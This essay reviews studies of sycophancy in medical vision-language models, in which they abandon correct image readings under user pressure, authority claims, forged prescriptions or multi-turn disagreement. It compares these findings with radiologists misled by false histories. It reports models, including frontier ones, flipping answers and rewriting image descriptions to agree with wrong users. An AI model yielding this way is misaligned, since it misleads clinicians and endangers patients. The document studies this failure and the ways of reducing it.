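
Both misleading versions named the same wrong diagnosis, so the extra 12-point fall must come from how the opinion was presented. Geduk and colleagues attribute it to the radiologist's authority, but the radiologist's sentence is also firmer. The other version's "thought to be associated with" is vague and could even describe two conditions that occur together, whereas radiologists often write "consistent with" when they mean a diagnosis. Attributing the radiologist's sentence to an unnamed person would show how much of the fall comes from the radiologist's title.

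*Who Endorsed It?* (2026) gives clearer evidence on professional titles, though only for text questions, by comparing endorsements from people at different levels of medical training. On one set of medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 got 54.3% right unaided. An endorsement of the correct answer from a first-year medical student hardly helped, while one from a board-certified physician raised accuracy by 38.1 points. When a board-certified physician endorsed a wrong answer, a smaller DeepSeek model became more confident in it.

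This ranking is much more orderly than the one Ping and colleagues found. It is also reasonable, since physicians are right more often than first-year students. Relying on the title is still risky, because a model can't verify it and a real physician can be wrong about a particular image.

#### Image cases and text cases

Geduk and colleagues found no significant overall difference between image and text cases in accuracy or in how often the models adopted the wrong diagnosis. The misleading versions lowered accuracy by different amounts on the two kinds of case, but this difference narrowly missed significance (P = .054). A moderate gap is therefore possible, but the study would almost certainly have detected a gap of 24 points, which Dietrich's models showed with the authority prompt.

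The models did about equally well on image and text questions here, so the result fits the idea that performance on image questions suffered more in Dietrich's test partly because those questions were harder. The support is weak, though, because the image and text cases described different patients, and 80 of the 100 images came from textbooks, which may have been in the models' training data.

The image cases may not have depended much on the images. The standard prompt mentions "the image and accompanying scenario", so the models may also have had a written description. DeepSeek V3.2 got 119 of the 200 cases right, including at least 19 image cases. Its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3, took no image input. If V3.2 couldn't read images either, text must have been enough to solve some of these cases. The cleanest comparison would present the same patients with the same wrong opinion twice, once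 with the image and once with an accurate description of it.

#### The models' own confidence

The models' confidence ratings were a poor guide to these errors. Under the neutral prompt, average confidence was 89.6%, but accuracy was only 58.8%. When the prompt included the radiologist's wrong opinion, confidence fell to 76.7% and accuracy to 35.5%, widening the gap from about 31 percentage points to 41.

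A doctor could still use the confidence ratings if models were noticeably less confident when wrong. After adjustment for other differences, correct answers had ratings only 3.5 points higher than wrong ones under the neutral prompt. When the prompt included the radiologist's opinion, the difference disappeared (−0.4 points, 95% confidence interval −2.1 to 1.4).

### Opinions with a percentage and a reason

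Real users often say how sure they are and why. Xue, Abbasi-Asl and Pedarsani (2026), in *Benchmarking and Mitigating the Impact of Noisy User Prompts in Medical VLMs*, included both in their benchmark, Med-CP. Each opinion follows a template in which the user gives an answer, a level of certainty such as 20 percent, and a reason. To generate the reasons, Xue and colleagues gave a medical vision-language model the image and the chosen answer and asked for a persuasive justification of no more than 30 words, even when the answer was wrong.

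The full benchmark has 89,727 multiple-choice questions from 43 public datasets, including X-rays, CT scans, skin photographs and microscope slides. Most of the comparisons between models use a sample of 407 questions:

| Model | No opinion | Wrong opinion | Wrong opinion with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.55% | 71.01% | 64.22% |
| Grok | 86.56% | 73.50% | 61.94% |
| Gemini | 87.68% | 56.75% | 58.25% |
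| MedGemma-4B | 83.07% | 64.26% | 64.26% |
| MedGemma-27B | 82.30% | 70.02% | 69.04% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.08% | 51.35% | 37.10% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 79.36% | 49.63% | 42.50% |

Gemini was the most accurate of these models when the user gave no opinion, but its accuracy fell by 30.93 points when the user gave a wrong one, compared with 11.54 for GPT-4o. These drops are smaller than those on Dietrich's image questions, perhaps because many of the questions here are easy, such as identifying the type of scan. Wrong opinions reduced accuracy more on harder tasks. MedGemma-4B's accuracy at grading lesions fell from 47% to 0%, which is again lower than confusion alone would produce.

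Xue and colleagues conclude that a user's opinion has more influence when it comes with evidence, but the effect varies by model. Adding a reason lowered GPT-4o's score by another 6.8 points and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's by another 14.3, made no difference to MedGemma-4B's, and raised Gemini's slightly. An invented reason can make a wrong answer more persuasive, but it also gives the model a specific claim to check against the image.

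#### Writing style, size and reasoning

Xue and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite the opinions in the styles of four kinds of user. Wrong opinions in the styles of a radiologist and a teaching physician lowered accuracy the most, while those in the styles of an internist and a researcher generally lowered it less. Three model families showed a similar pattern. This is partly sensible, because a radiologist's opinion on an image should count for more than an internist's. But rewriting changes the wording as well as the apparent speaker, and a teaching physician's style may simply sound more certain.

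Xue and colleagues report that larger models rejected wrong opinions no more clearly than smaller ones. This is true of Qwen2.5-VL, whose versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters both lost 29.73 points. But the small version of MedGemma lost 18.81 points and the large one 12.28, and Gemma 3, the general model on which MedGemma is based, showed a similar difference. Size may therefore help a little in some families, though even the large versions lost many correct answers.

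When given a wrong opinion, MedGemma-4B was less accurate if it reasoned step by step before answering (58.23%) than if it answered directly (64.26%). Accuracy was 60.19% with a majority vote over three reasoned answers, and the same when the model described the image before reading the question. It was lowest, at 55.03%, in a version that also asked the model to concentrate on the clinician's judgment and explain it before answering.

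These results are compatible with the advantage of reasoning models in Dietrich's test. Training a model to reason is different from telling a small model to think step by step, and a model that reads an image poorly can reason its way to the user's answer.

#### Whether more certainty means more yielding

Xue and colleagues tested the effect of the stated percentage on one model, MedGemma-4B. They didn't count how many answers changed. Instead, they measured how strongly the model preferred the correct answer over a wrong one:

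$$\text{preference} = p(\text{correct answer}) - p(\text{wrong answer})$$

As the user's stated certainty rose, this preference increased when the user was right and decreased when the user was wrong. Greater certainty therefore gave an opinion more influence, but the measure doesn't show how often the model changed its answer. For example, if the probability of the correct answer fell from 80% to 60% and the probability of the wrong answer rose from 10% to 30%, the preference would drop from 0.7 to 0.3, but the model would still normally choose the correct answer.

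A model can reasonably give more weight to a more certain user if certain users are right more often. But in a comparison across 38 datasets, Xue and colleagues found that wrong opinions substantially lowered MedGemma-4B's accuracy even when the stated certainty was only 40%. With four options, an opinion held with 40% certainty should only double the odds of the option it names, which is too little to overturn a fairly confident reading.

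It is unclear how far this applies to larger models. In the test by Yuan and colleagues, GPT-4o gave in least often to the confident physician. But the sentences in that test differed in much more than certainty, while the Med-CP test changed only the percentage.

### Training a model to weigh the opinion

Since instructions to reason had failed, Xue and colleagues trained MedGemma-4B to compare the user's opinion with the image. They gave GPT-4o each training image with its question, the correct answer and a user's opinion. GPT-4o wrote an explanation that described the evidence in the image, assessed the opinion, explained why the two agreed or conflicted, and then gave the correct answer. MedGemma learned to produce such explanations itself. The training set balanced right and wrong opinions so that MedGemma wouldn't learn to accept or reject them all.

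For comparison, they trained one copy of the model on questions and answers without opinions, and another on questions with opinions but no explanations. The training images came from four datasets of skin lesions, retinas, chest CT scans and chest X-rays. The tests used new images from these four datasets and images from five unfamiliar ones. The table gives average accuracy, with every wrong opinion accompanied by a reason:

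| Test | Before training | Answers only | Opinions and answers | Opinions and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar datasets, no opinion | 68.62% | 99.56% | 80.11% | 90.55% |
| Familiar datasets, wrong opinion | 44.75% | 91.18% | 76.28% | 91.25% |
| Unfamiliar datasets, no opinion | 72.07% | 64.33% | 66.43% | 81.83% |
| Unfamiliar datasets, wrong opinion | 52.01% | 44.05% | 50.75% | 63.84% |

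The text of the paper gives 68.31% for the last figure in the table, but the results for the five datasets average 63.84%.

On familiar datasets, training with explanations removed the harm from wrong opinions. Training on answers alone did almost as well, although it included no user opinions. The copy trained this way read these images almost perfectly when no one offered an opinion, and it lost only about 8 points when someone did. A model that already reads the images well seems to resist much of the pressure without special training, which again suggests that difficulty matters a good deal.

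On unfamiliar datasets, only the copy trained with explanations improved. Its accuracy rose by nearly 12 points when the user gave a wrong opinion and by almost 10 when the user gave none. A wrong opinion lowered its accuracy by 20.1 points before training and by 18.0 afterward, so most of the improvement came from answering more questions correctly overall, and only a little from better resistance to the user.

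The table also leaves out correct opinions, so it doesn't show whether the trained model still benefits from a user who is right. The balanced training set should help preserve that benefit, but GPT-4o wrote the explanations and no clinician checked them.

The averages combine very different results from the unfamiliar datasets. On chest X-rays from Shenzhen, the trained model scored 100% with or without a wrong opinion, but it had scored above 95% in both conditions before training. On microscope images from the BioMediTech dataset, its accuracy with wrong opinions rose from 10.39% to 55.20% after training. On slides of colorectal tissue, the trained model got 72.12% right by itself but only 38.79% when the user gave a wrong answer with a reason.

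## Disagreement and forged documents after a correct answer

In most of the tests so far, the model received the wrong opinion or history before it answered. In *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026) let four open-weight models answer first. A scripted user then disputed each correct answer for up to ten turns. In half the conversations, the user also attached a picture of a forged prescription that gave the wrong answer as the diagnosis.

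### Ten turns of disagreement

The test used 400 yes-or-no questions about real CT, MRI and X-ray images from VQA-RAD. The models were Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and MedGemma-4B. The user followed one of three scripts. In the insistent script, the user claimed no expertise and only became more emphatic. In the lay-to-doctor script, the user cited a neighbor, then a nurse, then a doctor. In the specialist script, the user first cited a radiologist colleague and eventually a hospital review board. Each conversation stopped once the model switched to the user's answer.

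Ahmed and colleagues also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The main version left open whether the documents were real. The other disclosed that they were synthetic and that no answer would affect a patient. The researchers ran each question with four models, three scripts, and both system prompts, with and without a prescription. This made 48 conversations per question and 19,200 in all.

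Without the disclosure, the models abandoned 5,195 of 6,488 correct answers, or 80.1%. The share ranged from 54.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B to 99.6% for MedGemma-4B.

A test with a single challenge would also have found a large effect, because without the disclosure, the first challenge overturned about 55% of correct answers. Ten turns give a model more chances to flip, which could inflate the ten-turn rates. A model that changed its answer at random on 5% of turns would flip in 40% of ten-turn conversations. Its flips would be spread over the ten turns, but across both system prompts, 65.2% of the observed flips came at the first challenge and 99.7% within three turns.

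Lucky guesses are a bigger problem, as in other yes-or-no tests. The four models together initially answered 67.6% of questions correctly. If they recognized some images and guessed yes or no at random on the rest, nearly half of their correct answers were guesses. Even if they abandoned all of those guesses, they also abandoned about 62% of their correct answers for images they had recognized. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the same calculation gives only 26%.

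### One prescription, opposite effects

The prescription made one model much easier to mislead and another harder. The table shows flip rates without the disclosure, counting only questions that the model first answered correctly both with and without the prescription.

| Model | Script | Words only | With the prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Insistent | 45.9% | 89.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Lay-to-doctor | 74.2% | 82.3% |
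| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Specialist | 90.7% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Insistent | 60.3% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Lay-to-doctor | 49.1% | 38.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Specialist | 77.7% | 50.9% |

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the forged prescription produced a statistically significant increase in the flip rate only in the insistent script. It may have supplied the authority that the insistent user lacked. In the specialist script, the user already cited radiologists, and the flip rate was about 90% with or without the prescription. MedGemma-4B flipped at least 97% of the time in every condition, so its rate had little room to rise.

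All three decreases for Qwen3-VL-8B were significant. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the prescription led this model to re-examine the image. They cite the questions it first got wrong, where the user defended the model's wrong answer. Qwen3-VL-8B still switched to the correct answer in 47% of these cases without the prescription and 70% with it.

However, the prescription gave the wrong diagnosis in every conversation. A model that treated it as unreliable and tended to give the opposite answer would produce both results without analyzing the scan again. Prescriptions with the correct diagnosis would distinguish the two explanations, but the experiment included none.

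The forgery was also crude, with placeholder names and only "YES" or "NO" in the diagnosis field. A realistic radiology report might be harder to reject. Because the user's messages also mentioned the prescription, the experiment can't separate the effect of the forged image from that of the text.

### Two kidneys

In one conversation, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B both correctly identified two kidneys on a CT scan. The user then attached a prescription with the diagnosis "NO". Both models replied that the prescription did not change what the scan showed, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B switched its answer to "No" in that same reply. Qwen3-VL-8B kept its answer for all ten turns.

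In 116 of its 715 flips with the prescription, Qwen2.5-VL-7B changed its answer but dismissed the prescription in its reasoning. The models had to answer first and then give one sentence of reasoning, so Qwen2.5-VL-7B had already written "No" when it dismissed the prescription, and the dismissal couldn't have guided the answer. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models that reason before answering. In those models, the reasoning and the answer nearly always changed together.

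Rejections in earlier replies are more informative, since the model had them in its input when it answered again. In 915 of 3,232 conversations with the prescription, a model rejected it while still giving the correct answer, and 40% of those 915 ended in a flip. The flip rate was 11% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 77% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, rejecting the prescription did little to predict whether it would keep its answer. Among conversations in which it kept its answer after the first challenge, it kept it to the end in 21.1% of those where it had immediately rejected the prescription and 17.0% of the others.

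Telling the models that the documents were synthetic had mixed effects. With the prescription, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's flip rate rose from 89.4% to 99.6% under the insistent script. Qwen3-VL-8B's flip rate fell from 77.8% to 47.3% under the specialist script, but those conversations contained no prescription, so something else in the added text must have caused the drop, perhaps the assurance that no patient was involved. Even with the disclosure, Qwen3-VL-8B sometimes answered "No" about the kidneys while also describing the prescription as a fictional placeholder and stating that the scan "clearly shows both kidneys".

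### Whether the model detected the finding

The model could have repeated the description in that reply from its earlier correct answer, which was still in the conversation, without using the scan. So although the model seems to have seen both kidneys and given in anyway, the reply doesn't establish that it did.

A model can abandon a correct answer because it guessed without detecting the finding, or because it detected the finding but deferred to the user. The user's objection may also change how the model interprets the image. These causes need different remedies, since better image reading would help a model that guesses but might do little for one that defers.

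In *Conviction Without Evidence*, Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model defends its answer better when it has the image. They gave a frontier model 60 questions from the Italian medical licensing exam, with either the real image or a blank one. When the user claimed that three specialists had agreed on another answer, the model changed 94.4% of its answers with the real image and 98.1% with the blank. When the user only asked whether it was sure, it changed 62.5% with the real image and 51.8% with the blank. A second model, tested only on the claim about specialists, changed 34.2% with the real image and 36.8% with the blank.

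So the image gave little or no protection. The test is weaker than it sounds, though, because the model answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly with or without the image, and the text supported those answers well. Only four questions clearly required the image. The model answered all four correctly with the image, then abandoned all four answers at the first challenge.

The transcripts show the model changing its descriptions as well as its answers. It described the blisters in one photograph as tense and correctly diagnosed bullous pemphigoid. After one challenge, it described the same blisters as rupturing and switched to pemphigus vulgaris, a different blistering disease. On a heart tracing, it ruled out the user's diagnosis because certain waves were absent, then reported those waves one turn later. The first descriptions make pure guessing unlikely in these cases, but they don't show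 whether the model later reinterpreted the image or just wrote a description to fit its new answer.

Islam and colleagues tried to reverse the effects of user pressure on models including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. When the user objected after a correct answer to a yes-or-no question about a pathology image, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned its reasoning in 95.7% of cases, GPT-5.4 Mini in 86.8% and Gemini 3 Flash in 58.4%. Yielding therefore isn't confined to models of 8 billion parameters or fewer.

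For three of the models, they then retested questions on which the model had yielded to all five kinds of pressure. They restored the model's earlier, correct reasoning, left the user's claim in the prompt, and let the model write only the answer. This recovered 79.2% of the answers on mathematics problems but only 31.4% on pathology images. In most of the pathology cases, the model still gave the user's answer despite having a correct argument in its input. That looks like deference, although these were the cases where its reading of the image was probably least certain.

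#### Planting a wrong reading

Bhowal and colleagues reused edited reasoning that implied a different answer, taken from their test of senior and junior authors. They presented it either as outside evidence or as the start of the model's own reply. LLaVA-Med gave the implied answer in 33.3% of cases when the text was outside evidence and 73.5% when it was part of its own reply. MedGemma's rates were 55.9% and 61.6%. A model like LLaVA-Med may therefore be less likely to base its answer on the image once its own reply contains a concession.

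They also replaced the image with a gray rectangle while keeping the edited text as evidence. If the image had been keeping the models from following the text, removing it should have made them follow the text much more often. LLaVA-Med's share of changed answers rose only from 36.3% to 38.7%, and MedGemma's from 55.9% to 68.3%. This suggests that the models made little use of the image. But the prompt in this comparison told them to rely only on the text, so the results probably understate how much the image normally matters.

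The models followed a change of side (left or right) less often than a change to any other clinical detail. When given the edited text as evidence, LLaVA-Med followed the changed side in 1 of 29 cases and MedGemma in 10 of 38. The models may make little use of the words "left" and "right", so these results don't necessarily show that they resist wrong-side claims.

#### Evidence from inside the models

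Researchers can also look for a correct reading in a model's internal numbers when its answer is wrong. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, used a simpler test on nine open-weight models with 1,000 questions about everyday photographs. They replaced each photograph with a black image and measured whether sentences such as "The image is completely black" became more probable, and how much the probabilities of the words in the model's answer changed.

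In 28.1% of the 9,000 cases, the black image had both effects and the model still answered as if it could see something. Hong and Quan call this visual sycophancy, although no user applied any pressure. In another 47.8%, the model refused or pointed out that the image was black. In an earlier version of the paper, Hong and Quan reported visual sycophancy in 75.9% of cases because they had counted many explicit refusals as made-up answers. They withdrew the claim that this failure dominates in the corrected version.

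A simple classifier detected whether the image was black from each model's internal numbers, with at least 99% accuracy for every model. But detecting a missing image is far easier than detecting a small effusion. Ahmed and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models can preserve visual evidence while giving a wrong answer. Hong and Quan now say only that the models detect the missing image, which is much weaker support for the idea that models detect a finding but yield to pressure.

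The evidence from medical images is mixed. Eldagla and colleagues, whose models never reported that an X-ray contradicted its report, tested whether InternVL2-8B was detecting contradictions without reporting them. They took the difference between the model's internal numbers for matched and mismatched pairs and added it to the model's calculations as it wrote. The model never answered "contradicts", even at the strongest setting, though "inconclusive" answers rose from 8.5% to 16.9%. This fits uncertainty better than an unreported detection, but the method was coarse and might have missed one.

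*Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) also suggests that the problem is in perception. A medical model's answers reflected about as much of the evidence for a lesion as its internal numbers contained. *MedProb* (2026), however, describes cases in which a classifier recovered the correct answer from a model's internal numbers after the model's reasoning had led to a wrong one. Neither test included a user who disagreed with the model.

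The timing of the text also matters. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) gave GPT-5.1 pictures of odd everyday scenes with false text, and the model scored 7.9%. It scored 84.2% when it described the picture before receiving the text and then weighed the two in a second step. With the same two steps but the false text present from the start, it scored 63.7%. Withholding the text therefore added about 20 points, and the two-step procedure accounted for most of the rest of the gain. Most of the other models benefited less, and one did worse. When GPT-4o wrote the false text for a subset of the pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0% even without the extra step.

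Guessing and weak perception probably explain much of why small models change their answers when challenged, but they don't explain well the cases where a stronger model first described the decisive sign correctly and then changed its answer. A better test would use only findings that a model reliably detects with the image and misses without it, and would examine the model's internal numbers before and after the objection.

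### Whether better-grounded models yield more

Aranya and Desai (2026) report in *To Agree or To Be Right?* that models that read medical images better were worse at keeping their correct answers when a user disagreed, which suggests that weak perception is not the main cause. They tested six open-weight models on 1,151 questions about radiology and pathology images. After a model answered correctly, the user cited a senior radiologist, a panel of five radiologists or a professional guideline in support of a wrong answer.

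Their measure of hallucination compares a model's output on a slightly blurred image with its output on a heavily blurred one:

$$\text{L-VASE} = H\bigl(\mathrm{softmax}(1.5\,\ell_{\text{weak}} - 0.5\,\ell_{\text{dist}})\bigr)$$

Here $\ell_{\text{weak}}$ and $\ell_{\text{dist}}$ are the model's raw scores for each possible next token with the slight and the heavy blur, respectively. Softmax turns scores into probabilities, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how uncertain those probabilities are. The subtraction removes some of what the model would have written without a clear image. A low score means the model is fairly certain once the image's contribution has extra weight, and Aranya and Desai treat this as good grounding.

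Their measure of sycophancy weights each abandoned answer by the model's original confidence $c_i$:

$$\text{CCS} = \frac{1}{3N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{p=1}^{3} c_i \cdot \mathrm{caved}_{i,p}$$

$N$ is the number of correct answers, $p$ is the kind of challenge, and $\mathrm{caved}_{i,p}$ is 1 if the model changed its answer and 0 if it didn't. The table averages their results over the three datasets:

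| Model | L-VASE (lower is better) | CCS (lower is better) | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.0% |
| MedGemma | 0.53 | 0.87 | 2.1% |
| MedVLM-R1 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 8.3% |
| LLaVA-Med | 0.76 | 0.64 | 19.0% |
| IDEFICS2 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 20.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.6% |

Aranya and Desai report a rank correlation of −0.53 between the two scores (P = .023), so models that hallucinated less tended to be more sycophantic. But they treat each model's results on three datasets as three independent observations. Across the six models, the correlation is −0.49, and two random rankings of six models would correlate at least that strongly about 36% of the time.

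Among the first five models in the table, a higher L-VASE score always goes with a larger share of answers kept. LLaVA-1.5 breaks this pattern, with the worst L-VASE score and almost no answers kept, and including it cuts the correlation from 1 to 0.43. Excluding it after seeing the results wouldn't be a fair test.

Part of the trade-off may also come from the measures themselves. A model that always yields has a CCS equal to its average confidence, as Qwen3-VL-8B nearly does on VQA-RAD (0.915 and 0.914). L-VASE measures uncertainty, so a confident model will tend to score well on it and badly on CCS. L-VASE also does not measure whether an answer is true, so a model that confidently invents findings could score well on it.

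Other experiments don't show the trade-off. Qwen3-VL-8B kept none of its answers when challenged in any of Aranya and Desai's tests. Ahmed and colleagues also used VQA-RAD, but found it the most resistant of the four models they tested. The two tests used different challenges and kinds of questions. An exact zero on every dataset is still odd, and may partly result from how the program detected changed answers.

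By contrast, among the five models that Islam and colleagues tested, the more accurate a model was, the less often it yielded when the question included a wrong answer. Gemini 3 Flash got 66.8% right without pressure and yielded 17.0% of the time, while Mistral Small 4 got 46.3% right and yielded 59.6% of the time. Accuracy isn't the same as grounding, and more of a weaker model's correct answers are lucky guesses, which it can lose under pressure. Still, these results make it unlikely that better image readers generally yield more.

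### Training on human approval

Aranya and Desai suggest that training on human feedback may explain the trade-off. In this kind of training, developers show people pairs of replies and ask which is better. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then adjust the original model to produce replies the reward model scores highly. If people slightly prefer replies that agree with them, the original model learns to agree. Medical images may make this worse, because a person who can't read the scan can't tell whether a model that stands by its answer is right.

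A slight preference can have a large effect. In the standard mathematical treatment, training changes the probability of a reply $y$ from $\pi_0(y)$ to

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behavior. Suppose that people prefer a reply that concedes over one that stands firm in 55% of comparisons. The usual reward model turns this into a reward difference of about 0.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of conceding by about 7.4, so a model that used to concede 10% of the time now does so 45% of the time.

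*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes earlier findings that some kinds of sycophancy in language models grow stronger after training on human preferences, but notes that how people's choices lead to the model's behavior is not yet fully understood. There is much less evidence for models that read images. Aranya and Desai compared six finished models rather than one model before and after such training, and they inferred from the models' behavior that Qwen3-VL and MedGemma had probably received more of it.

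Hong and Quan ran the closest thing to a before-and-after test. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to prefer its replies to real photographs over its replies to black images, hoping to make it rely more on the image. After training, it answered 99.7% of black images as if it could see something, up from 45.8%. Training on preferences can evidently weaken a model's use of the image, but in this study a program chose the preferred replies, and no user disagreed with the model.

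Newer training may also help. The two Qwen3-VL models refused to answer, or pointed out the problem, on 93% and 98% of the black images, compared with 47% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Hong and Quan suspect that changes in the later stages of training are responsible, though they can't rule out other differences between the generations. A proper test of the approval explanation would compare the same medical model before and after training on human feedback, and have users object to its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

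## What misleading histories do to radiologists, and how models compare

Radiologists work from the same requests, histories and old reports that mislead models. Researchers have given them misleading ones in tests since at least the early 1980s. Joann Elmore and colleagues published one of the best-known experiments in *JAMA* in January 1997. Ten radiologists, with 18 months to 20 years of experience, read mammograms (breast X-rays) from the same 100 women twice, five months apart. For half of the women, they had a detailed history the first time and only the woman's age the second time, and for the other half the order was reversed. The radiologists didn't know that the films were repeats or what the experiment was measuring, according to a University of Washington press release, *Interpreting mammograms radiologists less accurate in detecting breast cancer* (1996).

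Elmore and colleagues called a history "alerting" if it mentioned breast cancer in the woman's family, or a lump or other abnormality she had noticed. Alerting histories led the radiologists to recommend more follow-up tests for women without cancer, which lowers specificity. Histories with none of these features falsely reassured them about some women who did have cancer, which lowers sensitivity. Both effects fit a shift in threshold, with the radiologists needing less evidence to recommend follow-up after an alerting history and more after a reassuring one. If so, the alerting histories should also have helped them catch some cancers. The release gives no percentages. It describes the impact as small in its first line, but later quotes Elmore describing radiologists who know the history as "much less accurate".

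In the part of the experiment most like the tests on models, the radiologists read just five of the films a third time, now with a deliberately false history. On average, four of the ten radiologists changed their earlier diagnosis, and one of the ten changed an earlier recommendation about biopsy.

The four-in-ten figure counts any change of diagnosis, whether or not the first one was right, so it isn't a switch rate. Radiologists also change their minds when nobody misleads them. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) describes a study in which three specialists reread 60 abdominal CT scans, half of which they had originally reported themselves. They had major disagreements with their own earlier reports 32% of the time. A CT report leaves more room for disagreement than a mammogram, so the background rate among Elmore's radiologists was probably lower, but some of the four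 in ten would have changed anyway.

In another small experiment, Leslie, Jones and Goddard (2000) had radiologists report 50 CT scans twice, first with only the patient's name, age and sex and then with the original request. According to a review by Castillo, Steffens and colleagues (2020), *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting*, the request changed 19 of the 100 reports, mostly for the better. But five of these real requests contained incorrect information, and in three of those cases the report became less accurate.

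### Chest films with a suggested diagnosis

The same review covers an experiment by Doubilet and Herman (1981) on seven chest films with eight subtle abnormalities between them. Radiologists read each film once with an unrelated history and once with a history that suggested the abnormality. With the suggestive history, the share of abnormalities they reported rose from 38% to 84%. They also made nine false-positive reports, all of findings the history had suggested. Doubilet and Herman thought specificity fell, though seven films are too few to measure it.

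In *Tentative diagnoses facilitate the detection of diverse lesions in chest radiographs*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1986) found much less harm. Six radiologists read 43 chest films three times, either without a tentative diagnosis or with one that was correct or plausible but wrong. Correct diagnoses improved detection. Wrong ones led to very few false positives, and the radiologists reported the real abnormalities as accurately as they did with no tentative diagnosis.

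The study is too weak for this result to be encouraging. Castillo and colleagues scored it 2 out of 9 for quality and left it out of their synthesis because they found its outcome measures unreliable and couldn't tell cause from effect.

In *Effect of Clinical History on the Interpretation of Chest Radiographs*, Babcook, Norman and Coblentz (1993) showed radiologists children's chest films with a history of either bronchiolitis (an infection of the small airways) or a "well child". They deliberately included some equivocal films, and half of these came with the wrong history.

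When an equivocal normal film came with a false history of bronchiolitis, the radiologists reported significantly more features of the disease, and with more confidence. When an equivocal film did show bronchiolitis, a "well child" history didn't significantly reduce the number of features they reported.

Babcook and colleagues conclude that a history changes how radiologists interpret the features of an image, not only which diagnosis they choose when unsure. A model that describes the blunted angle of a nonexistent effusion makes a similar error, though the cause may differ.

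The two experiments may not conflict. A radiologist should rely on the history more when the film is ambiguous, and Babcook's group picked ambiguous films. Bronchiolitis also has vague signs, such as lungs that look slightly overinflated, which are easier to imagine than a distinct lump.

### A random number in place of a colleague's opinion

In *Biasing Influence of 'Mental Shortcuts' on Diagnostic Decision-Making*, Branch, Santana and Hegdé (2022) recruited 27 radiologists at the annual meetings of the Radiological Society of North America, 12 for a first study and 15 for a second. Before each mammogram, a screen displayed a percentage for two seconds. The radiologists believed it was another radiologist's estimate of the chance of cancer, but a computer had picked it at random.

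Each radiologist then estimated the chance of cancer before seeing the film, viewed the film, and estimated it again. Half of the films showed cancer. In the first study, the radiologists' initial estimates closely followed the random number (correlation 0.68), which was reasonable because they had nothing else to go on. But even after viewing the films, they couldn't tell those with cancer from the others. Their final estimates had an AUROC of 0.46, where 0.5 is chance.

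The second study added films with no number. The same 15 radiologists scored 0.71 on those films and 0.48 on films with a number. Branch and colleagues don't report sensitivity or specificity, because the radiologists answered with percentages rather than choosing between cancer and no cancer.

They conclude that the radiologists ignored the evidence in the films when given a number. But a random number would lower the AUROC even if the radiologists still used the films. If a radiologist read the film as well as before and then shifted the estimate toward the number, and these shifts varied as much as the film-based estimates do, the AUROC would fall from 0.71 to about 0.65. A fall to 0.48 would require much larger shifts or neglect of the film.

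The score of 0.48 is also imprecise because it comes from only about 90 readings. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.36 to 0.60, so the radiologists may have kept some of their ability. The paper also overstates the unaided score by describing it as highly accurate. In a separate analysis of the readings without a number, the link between cancer and the final estimate wasn't statistically significant (P = .12).

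The participants had only a few minutes to spare, many weren't breast specialists, and some films appeared for a fifth of a second. Neither viewing time nor specialty made a significant difference, however. Branch and colleagues call the result a proof of principle and expect smaller effects under most conditions. They add that each radiologist saw only twelve films and so had little chance to discover that the numbers were worthless.

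### What an accurate history adds

Accurate histories usually help radiologists. *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information* (Loy and Irwig, 2004) reviewed 16 studies in which the same readers read the same tests both ways. Accuracy improved overall, and no study found a significant decline. The improvement was smaller in the ten studies that used patients' actual information than in the six in which researchers made up plausible information.

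A later review by Kehn Yapp and colleagues found 22 studies, according to Health Imaging's *What impact do clinical histories have on radiologists' diagnostic performance?*. Radiologists did better with the history in 15 studies, about the same in six and worse in one. Castillo and colleagues also found a benefit overall, but they count the bronchiolitis experiment among the studies with a significant improvement, although their own table records more false positives and slightly worse performance for that experiment.

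None of these reviews gives an average gain, because the studies measured accuracy in too many ways. In one study that Brady describes, five experienced radiologists read 77% of plain X-rays correctly without clinical information and 80% with it. In another, with 109 X-rays and eight readers, the AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.84. A third, with 247 chest films and five readers, found no difference.

Three studies report both sensitivity and specificity. Two come from the review by Castillo and colleagues. In the third, *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging*, three radiologists looked for metastases that had spread through the blood.

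| Task | Information added | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle fractures on foot X-rays | Picture of the painful spot | 67% to 73% | 93% to 94% |
| Stroke on head CT | Mention of stroke in the request | 38% to 52% | 89% to 96% |
| Metastases in cancer patients | Clinical history | 48% to 60% | 93% to 92% |

Sensitivity rose in all three, with little or no loss of specificity, so the readers weren't simply more willing to report a finding. The stroke result is the least reliable because it compares patients whose requests mentioned stroke with other patients. The gain in the metastasis study could be due to chance (P = .15). Most of it came from the least experienced radiologist, whose sensitivity rose from 31% to 63%, while the most experienced radiologist's stayed at 56%.

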